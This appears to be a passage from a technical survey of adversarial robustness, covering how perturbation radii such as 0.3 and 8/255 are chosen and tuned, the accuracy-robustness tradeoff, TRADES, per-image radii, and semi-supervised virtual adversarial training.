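Above some radius, a higher robust accuracy is evidence that the model keeps its prediction when the correct label has changed. If 26% of digits can change class within a radius of 0.3, as in these results, a model that classified every point in the ball as people do would have a robust accuracy of at most 74%, because the test counts only the original label as correct. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3%. Fifty handmade digits are a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

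Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certificate, a mathematical proof that it gives the original label to 87% of test digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the program's images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, the network agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it covers many inputs for which the original label is no longer right.

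MNIST's simplicity helps explain how a network can do this. Most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 or lower a white one only to 0.6. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 then restores the original digit, although a person sees the grey strokes of a new one. Test accuracy does not reveal the fault because the test set contains only standard, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a good predictor of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

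Undefended networks do better on these images than adversarially trained ones. When people saw a new digit at ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. Across a series of networks, agreement with the human labels fell as the training radius rose.

A smaller radius reduces this problem, but distance in pixels still matches human perception poorly. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with two changes of the same ℓ2 length, 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds faint random noise. An ℓ2 ball around the photograph that is large enough to include the noisy image also includes the pineapple. They also prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as the classification task itself, because if every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another,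 comparing it with one labelled example per class would be enough to classify it.

### People and attacked photographs

The usual radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is much smaller than 0.3, and most images keep their class within it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how many do not. They trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and showed the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can classify images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had added features of another class rather than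 only blurring the original.

People classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Assuming they would also be right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and the curves level off near 90% robust accuracy however large the network and data set become. They take the similarity of the two figures as a sign that the limit comes from the attacked images.

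The human figure is a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. Some of the 2,629 images were probably hard to read even before the attack, since the network had already misclassified about 630 of them. But people also did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.46% is not a robust accuracy for people. An attack aimed at human vision might find more images that change class at 8/255. Still, 727 images are 7% of the test set, which is enough to rule out 100% as the target.

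Current networks are well below 90%. The highest robust accuracy I can find for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, from MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, which has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel from July 2026, lists this network as the most robust on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The survey's CIFAR-10 networks date from 2024 or earlier, but *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a slightly lower 74.97% in 2025. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, perhaps from an older copy of the leaderboard.

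Removing the invalid images from the test raises the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 79.49%, so label changes account for only a small part of its errors at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.4, label changes affect most of the hand-edited digits.

### What an attacker can do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the attacker premise, arguing that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. A real attacker rarely has to stay close to a given input. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, and someone who wants a camera to miss a road sign can cover the sign. Even an attacker who wants a change to go unnoticed has no reason to stop at 8/255 if 9/255 works better.

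Many systems face noise, blur and poor lighting rather than an attacker. For these, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) favours measuring the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations. A network can do well on this measure even if a few points in each ball cause errors. Designers still have to specify the threat, by choosing a distribution of perturbations that represents the real conditions.

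The main argument for norm balls is that they are simple enough to allow measurement and proof. Two laboratories can test their networks on the same problem, and a low worst-case loss gives a guarantee against every allowed attack. Nobody can prove a similar guarantee for "changes that a person would not notice" without first defining that set mathematically.

A norm ball can also be useful when the real attacker can make every change in the ball and others besides, because accuracy against this attacker can be no higher than robust accuracy on the ball. A network with a robust accuracy of 40% is then clearly unsafe, but one with 90% may be unsafe too. Resistance to the ball might also carry over to other changes. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained networks and found that adversarial training usually improved accuracy under random perturbations more than methods designed for that purpose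 did. Relying on such carry-over is risky, though, because adversarial training made networks in Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiments worse at handling a different kind of small change.

I think the defence works for research that compares training methods, where a common test matters more than a realistic one. It does not justify calling a deployed system secure because of its robust accuracy at 8/255.

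### An example where robustness must cost accuracy

The test radius also affects how much clean accuracy a robust model has to give up. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which some loss is unavoidable. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the example has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, except in a small share of cases where it has the wrong sign. Each weak feature is drawn from a Gaussian with mean +r for one class and −r for the other.

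Suppose the reliable feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and there are 10,000 weak features with r = 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Together, the weak features give much better clean accuracy than the reliable one.

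If the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06, it cannot reverse the reliable feature, but it can move the mean of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean in the other class. The table compares three classifiers. The middle one follows the reliable feature unless the average of the weak features opposes it by more than 0.015.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.03 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
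|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reliable feature, with exceptions | 99.7% | 89% | 6% |
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At ε = r, the attack only cancels the signal in the weak features, and the middle classifier loses 6 points of robust accuracy but gains nearly 5 points of clean accuracy. At ε = 2r, the attack reverses the signal, and no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and robustness.

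To see why, compare attacked inputs labelled +1 with unaltered inputs labelled −1. Their weak features have the same distribution. Only the reliable feature differs, being +1 for 95% of the attacked inputs and for 5% of the unaltered ones. Whenever the classifier answers +1, it is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the unaltered ones. Any combination of features is at most 95/5 = 19 times as common in the attacked group, so the share of correct answers there is at most 19 times the share of errors in the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, and therefore

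$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 19 \times \text{clean error}.$$

If the reliable feature is right with probability p, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. Here that factor is 19, so a clean error of 0.33% limits robust accuracy to 6.3%, which the middle classifier attains. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 95% must have a clean error of at least 5%.

Whether this attack preserves the correct label is debatable. An unaltered input whose weak features average −0.03 almost certainly has the label −1, even if its reliable feature is +1. The adversary has moved a +1 input to a region where nearly all unaltered inputs are −1, much as Tramèr and colleagues turned one digit into another. Someone who regards the ball as the set of harmless changes could reply that a radius of 0.06 is too large for this problem.

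### Whether the data or the training causes the loss

Yang and colleagues reject the conclusion that image classifiers face a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They point out that the two classes in the construction overlap, whereas real image classes are several radii apart, so an accurate and robust classifier should exist. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods that produce functions that change too quickly near the data or generalise badly.

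The measured distances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution above. Two examples lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.12 only if they differ by at most 0.12 in all 10,000 weak features. With a standard deviation of 1, this practically never happens. The sample would look well separated at ε = 0.06, even though high clean accuracy and high robustness are provably incompatible for this distribution. The separation of CIFAR-10 images therefore cannot rule out a similar conflict.

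Their training results support the generalisation part of the claim. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. Adding dropout raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy to 85.2% but lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 43.1%. Ordinary training reached 93.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the drop in clean accuracy remained.

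More data and longer training have since raised both accuracies. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data, largely on synthetic images from a generative model. Using a larger network and five times as many epochs raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. Better training can evidently recover much of the lost accuracy. But Bunzel finds that the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 average 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust of them has a clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

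Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, blame the training objective instead. They compared a PGD-trained network's scores on each image before and after an attack, and found that the scores changed less on images where the defence failed than on images where it held. They conclude that training made the network's scores too stable on the hard images and left the decision boundary poorly placed. The result may have a simpler explanation. Images close to the boundary need only a small change in score to be misclassified, so failures would tend to show small changes even if training had not made the scores too stable.

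These findings show that present methods lose more clean accuracy than necessary, but some loss at 8/255 may still be unavoidable. The invalid images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that at least a few of the perturbation balls around CIFAR-10 images cross into another class.

### Where 0.3 and 8/255 come from

Later work usually takes the two conventional radii, 0.3 and 8/255, from the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. They cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the ℓ∞ ball, who had used a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, but they give no argument for either 0.3 or 8/255 in their main text. The radius used for MNIST still varies. Yang and colleagues chose 0.1, and Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network that used 0.4.

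For MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is a convenient benchmark because it is demanding but networks can still pass it, since rounding can undo any change below 0.5 to a black or white pixel. However, it does not describe harmless changes well, because about a quarter of the digits edited by hand at this radius turned into other digits.

The case for 8/255 is better. That radius is less than a third of the one at which the balls of different classes in CIFAR-10 begin to overlap. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which 32/255 was enough to turn images of one class into another. After Bartoldson and colleagues ran their attack at 8/255, about 7% of the images were unreadable by their rule, including any that were unreadable beforehand. All this evidence came after 8/255 was in use, and it would support 6/255 or 10/255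 about as well. The strongest reason to keep 8/255 is that RobustBench tests its ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 networks at that radius, so a new result can be compared with many others.

A developer with a particular application has less reason to follow the convention. They can check a proposed test radius with the method of Tramèr and colleagues, by altering some inputs within that radius, deliberately trying to change their class, and asking people to label the results. If many of the labels change, the radius is too large for the task, even if it is numerically small.

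## What experiments show about the training radius

If adversarial training solved the min-max problem exactly, and leaving aside the difference between cross-entropy and error, the best training radius would be the test radius and would not need tuning. For example, if the test attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255, training at 8/255 minimises the worst-case loss over the same set of perturbations, while training at 4/255 or 12/255 minimises a different quantity.

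In practice, the best training radius can be larger or smaller than the test radius. A larger one may compensate for perturbations that the training attack misses, or for robustness lost on new images. A smaller one may work better when the network lacks the capacity to fit perturbations as large as the test radius, or when the training attack fails at that radius. Even in the linear regression of Javanmard and colleagues, where the attack is exact, the training radius with the lowest error under attack approaches the test radius only as the amount of data grows.

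### Five training radii and one test radius

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, and attacked all of them at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 was the most robust. The table compares it with the one trained at 8/255 and with their own PGD-trained network. The margin attack maximises the score of a wrong class relative to the true one.

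| Training | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy attack, 20 steps | Cross-entropy attack, 100 steps | Margin attack, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 88.0% | 47.6% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Bilateral, ε = 8/255 | 90.8% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bilateral, ε = 4/255 | 93.0% | 63.1% | 60.1% | 57.6% |

The bilateral figures are averages over three networks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method is a more likely one, because it differs from PGD training in two ways. It perturbs each image in a single step, from a random point in the ball towards the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. It also perturbs the label, moving part of the true class's probability to the other classes. In these experiments the true class kept at least nine times the share of any other. If the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 receive equal shares, the network is trained to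 give the true class a probability that can be as low as one half.

Training with a single-step attack probably explains the poor result at 12/255. Wang and Zhang observed gradient masking when they trained at 12/255 or 16/255: the loss became so jagged that its gradients were a poor guide for attacks. This is the same kind of failure as catastrophic overfitting, so it is weak evidence about multi-step training at those radii.

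The softened labels make the comparison between 4/255 and 8/255 harder to trust. Wang and Zhang wanted small input gradients because they expected gradient attacks to fail against them, however many steps the attacks took. But small gradients can also hide adversarial examples that an attack without gradients would find. The table shows some signs of this. Switching from the weakest attack to the margin attack does not lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy, but it lowers the bilateral networks' accuracy by 2.9 points at 8/255 and 5.5 points at 4/255, which shrinks the smaller radius's advantage from 8.5 points to 5.9. Wang and Zhang also tried perturbations made for other networks, but only against networks trained at 8/255.

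On SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs, training at 4/255 also gave higher accuracy than training at 8/255 under a 100-step margin attack (45.7% against 40.9%). The finding therefore holds on two data sets, but for one unusual method and mainly under gradient attacks, so it is weak evidence for halving the radius in ordinary PGD training.

### Varying the share of attacked examples

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) used PGD training and varied the training radius together with the share of examples in each batch that they replaced with attacked versions. They trained 50 combinations of these settings on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, ten times each, and attacked the finished networks at a fixed radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN.

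On SVHN, robust accuracy had several peaks and valleys as the radius and the share of perturbed images varied. It fell sharply when both were large, which Duesterwald and colleagues attribute to a network too small to fit so many strongly perturbed images. The best region was different on MNIST, and they conclude that no single pair of settings suits every problem. The broad pattern is credible because the results are averages over ten runs. The fine detail is less certain because they trained at only five radii per data set and filled in the rest by cubic interpolation.

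They then searched for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy, first without a limit on the loss of clean accuracy and then with one (1.6 points on MNIST and 14 on SVHN). The last column is the share multiplied by the radius.

| Data set and search | Share attacked | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share × radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no limit | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 0.42 |
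| MNIST, with limit | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.11 |
| SVHN, no limit | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% | 0.024 |
| SVHN, with limit | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% | 0.007 |

Without a limit, the best training radii were more than one and a half times the test radii. This seems to contradict Wang and Zhang, but only some of the training examples were attacked. To first order, attacking a share q of the examples at radius ε has the same effect as attacking all of them at radius qε, just as the even mixture of Goodfellow and colleagues acts like a radius of ε/2. By this measure, the most robust SVHN network had an effective training radius of about 0.024, slightly below the test radius of 0.03. The approximation is poor at a radius as large as 0.49, but it explains why a larger radius can compensate for a smaller share. Comparing the best radii of two studies therefore requires knowing what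 share of the training examples each study attacked.

The searches with a limit are more useful to a developer. On SVHN, the second setting lowered robust accuracy by 1.7 points and raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points. Robust accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, because two very different settings were almost equally robust. Grid search, random search and a method that models earlier results all came close to their best values after about 50 trials. Even 50 trials may be too many for a network that takes days to train adversarially.

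### How much of the variation comes from the radius

Developers often train a network on clean data first and then adversarially. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) investigated whether the two phases need different settings. They varied nine hyperparameters: the learning rate, momentum and batch size of each phase, the step size of PGD, the share of training given to the adversarial phase, and the share of attacked examples in each batch. They also varied the radius, the number of epochs and the number of attack steps, for a total of 19,208 configurations and about 50,000 GPU hours.

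With the remaining settings held fixed, often at poor values, tuning the phases separately reduced clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%. A developer would instead compare the best shared settings with the best separate settings. For that comparison, Mendes and colleagues report average reductions of 9% in clean error and 5% in adversarial error, with a maximum of about 30%. A 5% reduction would lower an adversarial error of 50% to 47.5%, a modest improvement given that the search space grew from 320 configurations to 2,560.

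The study cannot show how much of the variation the radius explains, because it includes only two radii per benchmark (2/255 and 4/255 for ImageNet, 4/255 and 8/255 for SVHN, 8/255 and 12/255 for CIFAR-10) and treats the radius as the strength of the attacker rather than as a setting to tune. But it shows that the radius interacts with other settings. On SVHN, clean error fell by at least 50% in one comparison in ten at 4/255, and by at least 65% in one in ten at 8/255. A sweep that keeps the learning rate fixed may therefore favour whichever radius suits that learning rate.

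In Wang and Zhang's method, the radius mattered, but a rough comparison suggests that it mattered less than label perturbation on CIFAR-10 and less than training length on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, reducing the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 raised accuracy under a 100-step margin attack by 6.1 points. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 added 1.9 points at 8/255 and 2.7 at 4/255. Perturbing the labels added about 12 points under a 20-step attack. On SVHN, the smaller radius added 4.8 points, while longer training added 8.0 points at 8/255 and 12.8 at 4/255.

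Mendes and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for such searches by testing settings with a weaker training attack. The errors with five or ten PGD steps usually predicted those with 20 steps well, with correlations always above 80%. With FGSM, the correlation fell as low as 53% at larger radii, so developers cannot rely on one-step training to choose among large radii.

### The penalty weight in TRADES

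Many later methods add a second setting that also controls how strongly training favours robustness. The best known is TRADES, a method from 2019 whose loss has one term for accuracy and one for stability:

$$J(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'\in\,\mathcal{U}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\theta,x)\,\|\,f(\theta,x')\big).$$

Here f(θ, x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, 𝒰 is the ball of radius ε around x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term rewards the correct answer on the original image. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the largest change in the prediction within the ball, whether or not the prediction was correct.

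Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, place TRADES in a family of methods by considering a similar loss,

$$J(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'\in\,\mathcal{U}} \big[J(\theta,x',y) - J(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary min-max loss, and λ = 1/2 gives Goodfellow and colleagues' even mixture of clean and adversarial loss. To first order, the second term equals λε‖g‖\*, so doubling the weight λ has the same effect as doubling the radius ε.

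The relation is different for TRADES itself. The divergence is zero at the original image and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and, for small perturbations, it grows with the square of their length. The penalty is then proportional to λε², so halving the radius means making λ four times as large to keep the same penalty. In larger balls, increasing λ can't always make up for a smaller radius. If a prediction is constant up to 4/255 and changes at 6/255, a penalty computed at 4/255 is zero for every λ.

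Wu and colleagues kept the radius at 8/255 and varied λ for networks of three widths, where width is a multiplier on the number of channels in each layer. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD.

| λ | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 | Clean, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% | 84.90% |
| 9 | 48.01% | 55.34% | 55.29% | 84.13% |
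| 12 | 47.87% | 55.61% | 55.98% | 83.59% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% | 82.21% |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% | 81.74% |

The best weight λ rises from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network widens. Developers had usually tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one. For the widest network, the usual value of 6 gives about two points less robust accuracy than the best weight, but 2.7 points more clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also varies little near the best weight. At width 5, it stays within 0.3 points for every weight from 9 to 21, so clean accuracy is again the better basis for choosing among them.

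Wu and colleagues explain the effect of width by dividing robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify an image correctly, and no perturbation in the ball may change the prediction. At λ = 6, increasing the network's width from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9%, but lowered the share of images with stable predictions from 69.3% to 67.3%. A larger λ restores some of the stability. Wu and colleagues also prove that the slope of the loss is at most proportional to the square root of the width, for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. This bound does not prove that the slope rises with width, but they measured steeper slopes in wider networks during training.

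They found the same pattern with a version of the second loss above, adapted to extend PGD training to other values of the weight λ. The best λ was 1.25 at width 1, 1.75 at width 5 and 2 at width 10, the largest value they tried. For the widest network, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%. As far as the linear approximation holds, λ = 2 at a radius of 8/255 corresponds to ordinary training at 16/255, twice the test radius. The wide networks therefore benefited from stronger regularisation than the plain min-max problem provides, whereas Wang and Zhang's networks did best with weaker regularisation.

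A wider range of attacks also supports this result. For the widest TRADES network, raising λ from 6 to 18 improved accuracy under all four attacks that Wu and colleagues ran separately. The gains ranged from 0.4 points, under an attack that uses no gradients, to 2.1 points.

Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues propose tuning it on a thin network and recording the ratio of the clean loss to the stability term at the end of training. They then train the wide network, raising λ whenever the wide network's ratio is below the recorded one and lowering λ whenever it is above. At width 10, this led to λ ≈ 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%, matching the manual search in 50 hours of computation instead of 192.

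### A different radius for each image

One radius for every image may be too large for an image near the boundary between classes and too small for one far from it. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, set the radius of each training image by

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class minus the highest probability that it gives to any other class. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, they used α = 0.58. An image that the network classifies correctly with full confidence ($d_i = 1$) then has a radius of about 14.3/255, and one that it misclassifies with full confidence has a radius of about 4.5/255.

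They justify the formula with a theorem that an attack of a given radius raises the loss more on images whose loss was already high. This is true of a logistic classifier, whose loss curve gets steeper as the margin falls. It cannot be true of every deep network, because the loss may be steep around an image with low loss and flat around one with high loss.

Fakorede and colleagues use a radius of 4/255 for every image in the first 80 of 110 epochs and apply the individual radii only afterwards. They cite earlier work that found small gradients at the start of training with a large radius, which can leave the network stuck in a poor region. Starting with a small radius avoids this.

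The table gives results for a wide CIFAR-10 network, tested at a radius of 8/255. MMA is an older method that sets each image's training radius to the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one radius | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |
| Radius from margin | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
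| Radius from spread of probabilities | 86.09% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

MMA seems slightly more robust than ordinary training under PGD but is more than seven points worse under AutoAttack. A sweep of training radii evaluated only with PGD could be misleading in the same way. The method of Fakorede and colleagues still gains about two points under AutoAttack, and they report similar or larger gains on SVHN and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

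It is less clear whether the gain comes from matching the radius to each image's vulnerability. The last row uses a different formula, in which $d_i$ measures how far the other classes' probabilities lie from that of the true class. With ten classes and the α of 0.62 that Fakorede and colleagues used, an image that the network confidently misclassifies gets a radius of about 9.7/255, while one on which all the probabilities are equal gets 8/255. This ordering is wrong for a measure of vulnerability, and no image gets less than 8/255, yet the results are almost the same. The larger radii in general, or the gentle start, may account for much of the gain. The method also still needs tuning, since Fakorede and colleagues chose α separately for each data set and training method, from 0.15 to 0.8.

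### Half a brightness step on video

A training radius that would be tiny for photographs can also fail on video. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect unusual events in surveillance video. In a test with a label for every frame, training at 1/255 or 2/255 reduced detection on unaltered videos almost to chance, while training at 0.5/255 was stable. They attribute the difference to the size of the input, often 100 or more frames of 224 × 224 pixels, because many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

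The size of the perturbation alone does not explain the collapse. Their network scores a video in chunks of 16 frames. Changing every value in 16 frames by 1/255 produces the same ℓ2 length as changing every value in one frame by 4/255, because √16 = 4. Mendes and colleagues trained an ImageNet network at 4/255 without a collapse of this kind. The starting network, the learning rate or the task may explain the difference, so a smaller radius may not have been the only remedy.

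Nafez and colleagues then used 0.5/255 for the main tests as well. On one standard collection of videos, their detector scored 87.1% under attack, where guessing scores 50%, while seven earlier detectors scored 11.2% or less. The improvement is large, but the radius at which training was stable also set the strength of the attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that radius is half a brightness step, which is smaller than any change an ordinary 8-bit video can contain. The test therefore covers an attacker who can alter the numbers inside the system, but not one who has to supply a video file.

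### A radius from the attack's success rate

Tables of data, such as loan applications, have no equivalent of a barely visible change in brightness. To choose a test radius for them, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, train a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) without any defence and look for the radius at which an attack removes 10% of its accuracy. For a forest that is 90% accurate, this is the radius at which accuracy under attack is 81%.

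The search starts with a guessed radius, measures the share of test inputs an attacker could successfully perturb within it, and adjusts the radius until that share is close to 10%. A tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so a solver can determine exactly whether a successful perturbation exists. The chosen radii ranged from 0.00015 for a dataset of online payments to 0.06 for German credit data, a factor of about 400, so a single conventional radius would not have suited all the datasets.

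Gerlach and colleagues fix the test radius first, without assuming that the training radius should equal it. They then tune the training radius together with the other hyperparameters for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This separates the description of the threat from the choice of training method, as the robust optimisation reading requires.

The rule for choosing the test radius does not reliably produce the 10% attack success rate it targets. In a later experiment, Gerlach and colleagues attacked newly tuned random forests at the chosen radii. The success rates, calculated from the median accuracies, were about 1% on census data, 4% on credit data, 10% and 11% on two small data sets, 29% on malware data and 87% on payment data. The new forests had different hyperparameters, and Gerlach and colleagues had already found that deeper trees could be vulnerable at smaller radii.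 A radius that produces a mild attack on one forest can therefore greatly reduce another's accuracy.

The rule also bases the radius on the model rather than on the attacker. Gerlach and colleagues prefer a low success rate partly because detectors are likely to flag larger perturbations, but they do not measure what a fraudster could alter. A more fragile forest would lead to a smaller test radius, though the fraudster's options would be the same. The method is useful for comparisons of similar difficulty on different data sets, but it cannot replace knowledge of which features an attacker can change and by how much.

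### Noise instead of an attacker

When the aim is to withstand ordinary noise, the training ball can be much smaller than the disturbance. If noise adds an independent random value with standard deviation σ to every pixel, the resulting change in the loss has standard deviation σ‖g‖₂, to first order. An adversary with an ℓ2 ball of radius ε can raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, which equals that standard deviation when ε = σ.

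On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. An ℓ2 ball large enough to contain it would also contain many images of other classes. But a worst-case perturbation of length 0.1 already has as large an effect as this noise typically does, and the noise has a larger effect than a worst-case perturbation of length 0.2 in only about 2% of cases. If the gradient has a similar size at every pixel, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0018, or half a brightness step. Training with a larger radius may reduce clean accuracy while adding protection that is rarely needed against random noise.

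The calculation supports small radii for common corruptions that resemble random noise. It is less informative about blur and fog, which change neighbouring pixels together and may align with the gradient more than independent noise does. It does not apply directly to transfer, where developers adapt a trained network to a new task, but no attacker sets a minimum radius there, so a developer can use the smallest radius that improves accuracy on the new task.

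### Radii in embedding space

Text is made of discrete symbols, so a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. But a language model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and adversarial training can perturb these vectors. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) do this in *Small Data, Big Noise* while fine-tuning language models (adapting already trained models to new tasks). They adjust only a small number of parameters and aim to help the model cope with typing errors and changes of subject or style when it has few training examples.

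Their basic version uses an ℓ∞ ball around the embeddings. The formula is the same as for images, but the radius is harder to interpret because pixel values have a fixed range and a smallest visible step, while the scale of the embeddings depends on the model. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave an ordinary model's predictions unchanged, but the same ε would then allow perturbations only a tenth as large relative to the embeddings. A radius copied from one language model to another can therefore allow perturbations of a very different relative size. Dividing the radius by the typical size of an embedding value would fix this problem, but it still wouldn't show which sentences, if any, lie inside the ball.

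Cohen and colleagues illustrate their choice of set with two-dimensional plots, in which regions drawn around clean sentences also cover sentences with errors or from another source. The plots make the idea plausible but cannot establish a radius. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses most of the distances, so points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the original space. Measuring how far real misspellings move the embeddings in the full space would be a direct check.

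For some errors, no ball of reasonable size is suitable. A missing letter can make the model split a word into entirely different tokens, which moves the embeddings a long way. For these cases, Cohen and colleagues replace the ball with a finite set of real texts, which the inner maximisation searches. One version of their method lists possible character edits and uses gradients to select a damaging one, and another uses a language model to write variants of the sentence. The developer then has to decide how many edits to allow and which rewritten sentences keep the original meaning, instead of choosing a radius.

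## Virtual adversarial training and its two settings

Adversarial training needs the correct label y of every input it perturbs, because the attack raises the loss J(θ, x, y), which depends on y, and the parameter step then lowers it. Labels are often the most expensive part of a data set, and a hospital may hold 50,000 scans but have a specialist's reading for only 500. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) can also learn from the other 49,500, because it compares the model's predictions on the original and perturbed inputs, which requires no label. It adds the difference to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Its two settings are the radius ε of the perturbation and the weight α of the penalty.

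### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Semi-supervised learning fits a model to a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) defines the labelled pairs as drawn from a joint distribution p(x, y) and the unlabelled inputs as drawn from the corresponding distribution of inputs, p(x). The unlabelled inputs show where inputs are common and where they are rare. If the inputs form clusters and each cluster belongs mostly to one class, the boundary between classes should run through the gaps between clusters, and a few labels are enough to identify each cluster's class.

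A method that trains on unlabelled inputs needs a substitute for the label. Pseudo-labelling, an older method, uses the network's most likely class if the network is confident enough. VAT instead uses the whole vector of predicted probabilities. It is a form of what Oliver and colleagues call consistency regularisation, which penalises a network for changing its prediction when its input changes in a realistic way.

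In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) show the effect on eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the network's decision boundary cut through the clusters, and the penalty was high at the points near it. Reducing the penalty there pushed the network towards giving all the points in a cluster the same label.

### The perturbation and the penalty

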